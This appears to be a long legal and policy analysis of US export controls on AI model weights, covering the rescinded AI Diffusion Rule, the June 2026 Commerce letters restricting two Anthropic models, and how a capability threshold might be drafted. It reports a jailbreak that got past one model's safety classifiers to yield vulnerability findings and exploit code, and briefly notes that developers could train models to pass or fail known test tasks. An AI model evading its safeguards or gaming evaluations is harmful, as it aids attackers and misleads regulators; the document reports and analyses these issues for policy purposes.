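In the regulatory text, the presumption of denial applied to end users headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, outside the United States and 18 listed allies and partners. A Brazilian company could therefore expect BIS to refuse it the weights even if it kept them in Germany. Under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, a German company could receive the same weights without applying for a licence and could even store them in Brazil, though not in Macau or the D:5 countries.

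The entry also exempted some deemed exports from its licence requirement. The requirement did not apply when a company headquartered in the United States or a listed country released weights to its own permanent regular employees, whatever their nationality. An American developer could have let a permanently employed Chinese researcher work with a controlled model without a licence under this entry.

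Companies storing weights abroad under the exception had to meet security guidelines. The main requirements were these:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met a demanding federal security standard.
- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- The company had to check staff with unescorted access against sanctions lists and run a programme to detect insider threats.
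- The data centre needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- The company had to limit how much data could leave through any connection to the weights.

The last requirement included a test that depended on the model's size. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for sending prompts and receiving answers. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the company would have had to restrict any connection that allowed roughly 127 kilobytes a second or more, which is slow for an ordinary office network.

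BIS placed no new restriction on customers who only used a model over the internet. It saw this access as a way for people abroad to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A foreign customer could therefore have used a controlled model for a task that worried BIS without a licence under 4E091, as long as the weights did not move.

### Non-enforcement in May 2025

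The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for some other provisions, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, notes in a decision on the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace it. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, told the bureau's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

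The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes objections from chipmakers, Microsoft and the European Commission to the limits on chip sales and the sorting of countries into tiers. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) adds that some AI companies had publicly supported the rule. The dispute was mostly about chips, so it offers little evidence on whether a compute threshold for model weights would have worked.

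Kessler spoke of sharing AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, but the administration did not say what a new rule would contain. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS would not enforce the rule before formally revoking it. The entry therefore remained in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to determine whether the department's press release was itself a "rule".

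At least one model appears to have crossed the threshold within about a month of BIS publishing it, before companies had to comply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, a closed model released in February 2025. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from a model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. Such an estimate would be a weak basis for enforcement, because the developer holds the records needed to confirm or dispute it.

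### The attempted replacement and the removal of 4E091

The project appeared in the government's public list of planned rules as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", according to the docket record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). The entry itself, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), was narrower than the title. BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the changes and to issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad securely. That wording left open whether BIS would keep a control on model weights in some form.

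On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on 13 March without a public explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft would have sorted chip sales by the size of the planned computing cluster, with quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more. Buyers of the largest clusters would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. A US official told Reuters that the proposal never got beyond an early draft. Nothing in the article suggests that BIS was preparing a new threshold for models.

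BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the data-centre control. The Vanguard USA quotes the agency as saying that the old rule "has never been enforced". That does not explain why BIS would want no control on weights at all, particularly after it had restricted two models by letter in June. The headline summaries of the November rule by WilmerHale, the National Law Review and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) give no reason specific to 4E091, the control on weights, and mention no plan to replace it.

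## The June 2026 letters that restricted two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic released on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

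Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still reach nothing harmful. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test the safeguards before the launch. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

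### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports. It would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

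A foreign person is, roughly, any individual who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have counted as one, and the company would have needed a licence to let her work with the models. Entry 4E091 was less restrictive for both permanent employees and customers who used a model over the internet.

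Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

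The second ground fits a worldwide requirement poorly because it concerns a limited set of countries, and Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would be hurt if the United States could turn off AI models overnight.

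### The finding behind the letter, and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick did not give specific details of the national security concern in his letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

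Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* summarises press reports on how the government learned of the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told US officials about it, and two senior officials then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified it. Another report attributed the letter partly to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access. That would be a separate concern, about who was using a model rather than a flaw in its safeguards.

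David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the letter its fullest public defence, which appears in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic accepted that the technique got past its safeguards but disputed that this mattered much. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave users none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

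These results come from a company with a strong interest in them. The National Security Agency reportedly verified the jailbreak, but that does not contradict the results, because a jailbreak can work as described and still give an attacker nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

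Anthropic also objected to the standard that the decision implied. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to take a model off the market, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models almost entirely. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal earlier that month, which may make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the government should have stayed out.

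### From partial exemption to full withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but he did not mention Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex listed more than 100 US institutions as partners, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

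Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to tell what standard the earlier ones had failed to meet.

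Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes his letter of that date, under which a licence is "no longer required" for the export, re-export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic announced the same day that the controls on both had ended. S&P Global (2026), however, describes the government as having "partially reversed" the restriction, and the National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

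The confusion probably arose because access to Mythos 5 stayed limited after the legal requirement ended. Anthropic had never offered the model to the public, and on 30 June it was still working with the government to widen access among its Project Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

| From | Licence requirement under the letters | Access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
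| 12 June | Both models, for all foreign persons | Neither model for any customer |
| 26 June | Unchanged, except that Mythos 5 is exempt for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's | Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | None | Fable 5 for the public again from 1 July, Mythos 5 still for selected organisations |

Baran reports that Lutnick cited BIS's updated evaluation of the risk of diversion and several commitments by Anthropic as reasons for the withdrawal. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back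 online after a two-week government standoff*.

### A judgement without a published criterion

The government was concerned about the combination of what the underlying model could do and how easily someone could get past its safeguards. Lutnick later wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the department published no test, no score that a model had to stay below, and no standard for safeguards. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. The first letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published a copy it had obtained.

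Other developers cannot work out a rule from the decisions themselves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of that model without safeguards would give both the same result and could not explain why one came back before the other. A rule about safeguards would have favoured Fable 5, which had stronger ones, but Mythos 5 came back first. The list of approved users presumably made the difference, and a capability threshold alone would not take that into account.

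GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though, according to Anthropic's tests, it could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. The June letters would not have bound another company that had developed a model slightly better than GPT-5.5 at finding software flaws, but that company could not have known whether it would receive its own letter if it released the model.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the first letter "standardless". The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Forecast International, likewise objected to the lack of a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. An executive order of 2 June had given several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, but Lutnick sent his letter ten days after the order.

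The lack of a criterion also made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The cyber concern may still have been genuine, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. But if the government had published a threshold, outsiders could at least have compared Fable 5 with it.

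House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked for such a standard on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them all against one standard. They also requested the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the criteria for lifting the restriction, and asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

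Anthropic proposed criteria of its own when it announced the return of Fable 5. It is drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
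- how easily others can find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. The proposal had no published cut-off for government action at that stage. It also scores safeguard failures rather than models themselves, so a developer could not use it to determine whether a model needed an export licence before anyone had found a jailbreak.

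### Kessler's testimony and the objections in Congress

Under Secretary Kessler answered questions about the letters at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said the restriction had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

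Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for that work. His answer did not include the tests CAISI had used or the result that had justified the letter.

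Jayapal worried that BIS was enforcing export controls ad hoc. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected more broadly that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic for cooperating but questioned whether the government could make the next developer do the same. Kessler replied that companies now knew that if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." That warning makes the process less voluntary than it sounds, although BIS still has no published standard for when it would act.

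The Republican objections were partly about how BIS used its resources. BIS was seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Bill Huizenga of Michigan asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors, such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables.

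Kessler told the committee that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. In reply to Self, however, he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". The answers are compatible but gave developers little idea of what the rules would contain, and the November rule did not settle the matter.

### Other developers

On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called it a short-term step towards wider availability. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes it as a request. OpenAI reportedly also agreed to give the government the right to approve certain customers.

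No available account describes a similar export-control letter to OpenAI or any other model developer. In mid-June Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no other developer received a letter, though, because BIS does not have to publish them. When BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by letter in April 2025, the public learned of it from Nvidia's securities filing.

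### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court before the government withdrew it, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a US company that builds software for litigators, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said it had instantly lost its main development tool, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It argued that it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors while Fable 5 was unavailable.

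Legion claims that the government exceeded its powers under three statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many US sanctions; the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions; and ECRA. Legion also argues that Fable 5 or its outputs are "informational materials", which the emergency powers act shields from control. That argument may be less important than the others, because Lutnick's two stated grounds do not include that act. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and to block it with a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

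A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, which left the court with no active restriction to block. The government could argue that the case is moot because there is no live dispute left to decide. Legion could answer that the Commerce Department expressly reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. The case's current status is unclear, and press coverage of the filing and the withdrawal does not report a ruling on the injunction or the letter's legality.

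## Whether a model is an item and remote use is an export

Legion's lawsuit disputes the Commerce Department's power over Fable 5, and a published threshold could face the same objection. ECRA lets BIS control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. If a model is none of these, or if answering a prompt exports nothing, even a well-designed threshold would cover little.

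### Weights as software or technology

The EAR define software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. The code that runs a language model fits this definition, but the weights fit it poorly. In the toy model that prices houses, the program is "multiply the area by the first weight and add the second", and the weights, 3,000 and 20,000, are numbers it uses. The best argument for calling weights software is that they determine nearly everything a language model does, so they work like a program produced by training. BIS did not take this view in 2025, when it listed 4E091 as a technology entry.

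Whether weights count as technology or software affects a developer's own staff. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving weights to a foreign engineer in California can therefore require a licence if they are technology, but probably can't if they are software with no source code.

Under ECRA, technology "includes" information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. The EAR definition is similar and adds a note on the forms technology can take, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and "models". Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have referred to today's AI models.

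Information is therefore technology only if some item depends on it, as a turbine depends on its blueprints. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic identified no such item. Lutnick could have argued that the software that runs a model can't operate properly without the weights, which makes them necessary for its use. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to the weakest chatbot. He could also have pointed to what people make with a model, such as code that exploits a software flaw. That is closer to the government's concern, but a skilled person can write such code without the model, so it is harder to call the weights necessary.

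The EAR set a stricter test for most technology on the Commerce Control List, which is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item. Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. The regulations give the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. If methods A, B and C can reach only 399 megahertz, and a manufacturer has to add D and E to reach 400, only D and E are "required". Nobody can divide a model's weights this way, because the same billions of numbers help it write exploits and summarise tax law, and no known subset accounts for the exploits alone.

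BIS could avoid most of this difficulty by naming weights in a new entry, as it did in 4E091. An exporter would then not have to find another listed item for which the weights were required. Someone could still argue that weights are not technology under ECRA, but the statute's definition uses the word "includes", which suggests that Congress did not mean it to be exhaustive. No court tested the point under 4E091, because BIS never enforced that entry.

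An entry for a "model" would be less certain than one for weights. Mayer Brown says that if the June letter classifies the models themselves, it does something new, because the January 2025 rule covered only weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a rule would have to specify whether it classifies the shared weights, the software around them or the finished product.

### What a prompt releases

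Customers of a closed model only send prompts and receive answers. BIS has issued three advisory opinions on similar arrangements, none of which involved a language model.

A company that rented out computing capacity asked in 2008 whether the EAR covered its service. BIS (2009) replied that the EAR did not, because the company was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The company also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS added that sending controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, to a customer would be an export. It also warned that section 744.6 of the EAR restricts Americans from knowingly helping with certain missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, even through a service that is otherwise outside the EAR.

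BIS's advisory opinion "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" is dated 11 January 2011 (BIS, *Advisory Opinions*). In it, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT administrators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that BIS's first two opinions on cloud computing covered a limited range of scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the provider's customers.

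BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a chatbot. It dealt with customers abroad who used an application on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government using encryption software that it could not have downloaded without a licence. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this view literalist, because the customer can use the software as if it were installed locally. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when.

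On this reasoning, a customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 on a US server does not receive the model. Lutnick nevertheless treated such access as a "release" while the three opinions were still on the BIS website. The EAR use the term "release" for inspections that reveal technology or source code to a foreign person, and for spoken or written exchanges of technology or source code. Reading an answer from Fable 5 does not reveal its weights.

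The government's best reply is that a language model does more than the services BIS considered. The company in the 2009 opinion ran its customers' programs on their own data and could not see what the customers were doing. Anthropic supplies the model, can monitor the conversation, and returns information the customer may not have had. If an answer explains how to make a controlled item, the answer could be technology, which would fit the reservation BIS made in 2014. But the licence requirement would then depend on the content of each answer. A customer who asked Mythos 5 to shorten an email would receive nothing controlled, even if the model far exceeded a capability threshold.

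BIS could regulate some remote use without calling it an export. In 2021 it extended section 744.6 to Americans who support military-intelligence users in certain countries. An American developer that knowingly served Chinese military intelligence could violate that section even if no item left the United States. This restriction would be much narrower than the June letter, which covered every foreign person.

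In its November 2026 data-centre control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote use by controlling the chips. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" on sending chips to restricted companies. If an operator later starts serving those companies above the limit, BIS counts the change as an in-country transfer of the chips. WilmerHale thinks the rule still appears to regulate the service itself, which would be a significant exception to the 2009 opinion and might exceed BIS's authority.

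National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the new control does not cover computing power rented from a US data centre, because the chips there have not been exported. BIS could regulate weights in much the same way once a developer sent them abroad, by making the licence depend on whom the foreign data centre serves. It has already used chip licences to restrict weights. When it allowed H200-class chips into China in January 2026, cloud operators had to promise not to transfer weights trained on them, the National Law Review reports. None of these controls would cover a model that runs in Virginia and answers a customer in Shanghai.

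### The Remote Access Security Act

A House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), would give BIS direct authority over remote access by adding it to the activities that ECRA covers. According to The Lobby News' summary, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. BIS could add other forms of access by regulation.

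This definition would cover the customer in Shanghai. It would apparently also cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who used a model hosted in Virginia, because it depends on her nationality and the model's location, not on whether she is abroad. Using the power would require a determination that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House also included a duty to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations.

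The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). It had passed a similar bill, H.R. 8152, in the previous Congress. The Senate referred H.R. 2683 to its banking committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*), and the bill had not become law by mid-November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland does not name the Remote Access Security Act among them in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

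Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which endorses the bill, calls the present situation a "loophole". The bill is weaker evidence that BIS lacks this authority than it may seem, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court also warned against interpreting a statute through a later proposal that never became law. BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence, since it told companies for years that remote use of software was not an export and, according to WilmerHale, then lobbied for the bill.

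BIS could withdraw the opinions and redefine "release" by rule to include remote use. That would give companies notice of its position, but BIS can't expand ECRA's definition of an export, which is sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The bill would settle whether ECRA covers remote access, but not whether a model is an item, because the bill's definition also requires access to an item.

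### Published weights

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. With a few exceptions, BIS can't require a licence for published technology or software, however high a model scores on a test. An entry for models that could complete a defined cyberattack would therefore not cover any open-weight model with that capability, even if the entry did not mention open models.

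BIS's older guidance applied the exclusion to technology that becomes public through the transaction itself. On that reading, a developer would need a licence to send a model's weights to one company in Brazil but could post the same weights publicly without one.

Whether weights count as published is less clear when a developer lets anyone download them but attaches conditions. A licence that forbids passing the weights on probably restricts further dissemination, but one that bans certain uses does not necessarily do so. BIS could settle this by defining "published" for model weights.

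BIS could also amend section 734.7 to keep some published weights under control, as it has done for some software and files. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless its source code is also public and, if the encryption is non-standard, the publisher has notified BIS. Files for making a firearm also remain subject to the EAR after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The firearms exception is the better precedent for a capability threshold because it applies to files that a machine can use directly to produce something dangerous.

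Such an amendment would mainly affect American developers, because BIS would need a separate basis for jurisdiction over weights trained and published in China. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced in July 2026 that it would publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model, for example. The foreign direct product rule for model weights might have supplied that basis, but the November rule removed it, as Holland & Knight notes.

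### Free speech and source code

A licence requirement for publishing weights would also raise a First Amendment question that courts considered for encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It held the rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and adequate judicial review.

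The decision is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid, because the rules had changed. The Sixth Circuit also wrote that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than necessary.

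Neither court considered anything like model weights. The strongest argument for protecting weights is that they are information, and that researchers publish and study them to learn how models work. But both courts relied on the fact that people read and write source code, and nobody can read ideas from a list of a trillion numbers. In that respect weights are closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* majority left out of its ruling. Weights could still receive some protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated computer programs as speech but upheld an order against posting one that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

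A capability threshold would help the government here because it would restrict weights based on what a model can do, not on any idea they express. Publishing the threshold would narrow the official discretion that troubled the *Bernstein* majority, though BIS would still need clear grounds for refusing a licence and a deadline for deciding. The constitutional risk seems much smaller if BIS leaves section 734.7 unchanged. A company that sends confidential weights to a customer under contract has a weaker claim to be speaking to the public than a researcher who posts them online. The text a model produces raises a separate question, which neither encryption case resolves.

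### Emerging technology under section 4817

Lutnick based the June letter partly on section 4817 of ECRA, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies". ECRA does not define "emerging" or "foundational". To be covered, a technology must be essential to national security and must not already belong to certain categories of "critical technologies", which include items controlled for regional stability.

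The exclusion may have been a problem for the letter. In July 2026, the National Law Review noted that 4E091 was still in the regulations, in the section on regional stability. If Anthropic had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model's weights were arguably already in an excluded category. This objection no longer applies because 4E091 was removed in November.

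The government must also take three things into account when it identifies such a technology:

- how far other countries have developed it
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- how well the controls would limit its spread abroad

Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would do badly on these factors and that any new ones should be narrow. Part of her case has gained support since her article, because CAISI judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. But the factors are considerations to weigh, and ECRA sets no minimum score. BIS could address the point about foreign models by basing a threshold on an ability that they don't yet have. It could not do this as directly with a limit on training compute.

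Section 4817 expressly allows interim controls, including a notice to one person that an export needs a licence, so BIS can use a letter. These controls can cover only technology that the government has identified through the section's own process, which includes public comment. BIS named AI as a candidate in a 2018 request for comments, but available accounts of the June letter mention no later finding about models like Mythos 5.

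Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22(b), concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries. The best argument for applying it worldwide is that diversion can start anywhere. Chinese military intelligence could use an account opened in Germany, just as a smuggler can buy chips in Malaysia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent". The wording of section 744.22(b) supports that objection, because "specific exports" does not naturally describe all exports to everyone. The risk that some users might pass on access also does not obviously extend to a Canadian employee whom Anthropic has vetted.

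A published rule would not need either provision, because ECRA also gives BIS general authority to control items for reasons of national security and foreign policy. BIS could use that authority to create an entry for weights with its own reason for control, and choose which countries exporters need a licence to ship to. It could then keep section 744.22 for particular customers it suspects of working for military intelligence.

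## How a capability threshold for models could be written

If BIS used its general authority under ECRA to create an entry for model weights, it would have to describe those weights in terms an exporter could apply. TPP and training operations gave it ready-made units for chips and for 4E091. Capability has no such unit, so BIS would first have to decide what counts as evidence of it. These are the main options, with invented wording for each:

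| Basis of the threshold | How an entry might put it |
|---|---|
| Score on a named test | "completes at least 60% of the tasks in version 2 of test X" |
| Defined dangerous task | "can take control of a fully updated server without human help" |
| Help to a human attacker | "doubles the share of novices who complete task Y" |
| Margin over open-weight models | "scores at least 10 points above the best published model on test X" |
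| Developer's designation | "a model that its developer has placed at its highest cyber risk level" |
| Government list | "Model A and Model B" |
| Compute, then capability | "took more than 10^25 operations to train and completes at least 60% of the tasks" |

### Scores, tasks and help to attackers

A score on a named test is the easiest of these thresholds to apply, because the exporter only has to run the test and compare the result with the number in the entry. But the entry would cover only what the test measures, so a model that scored below the threshold would need no licence even if it was unusually good at attacks the test left out. Once the leading models complete every task, the score also can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. BIS would then have to amend the entry to name a harder test.

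BIS would also have to decide whether to publish the tasks. Developers need to be able to run the test to classify their models, but they can train a model to pass or fail tasks they have seen. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. The White House finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unpublished.

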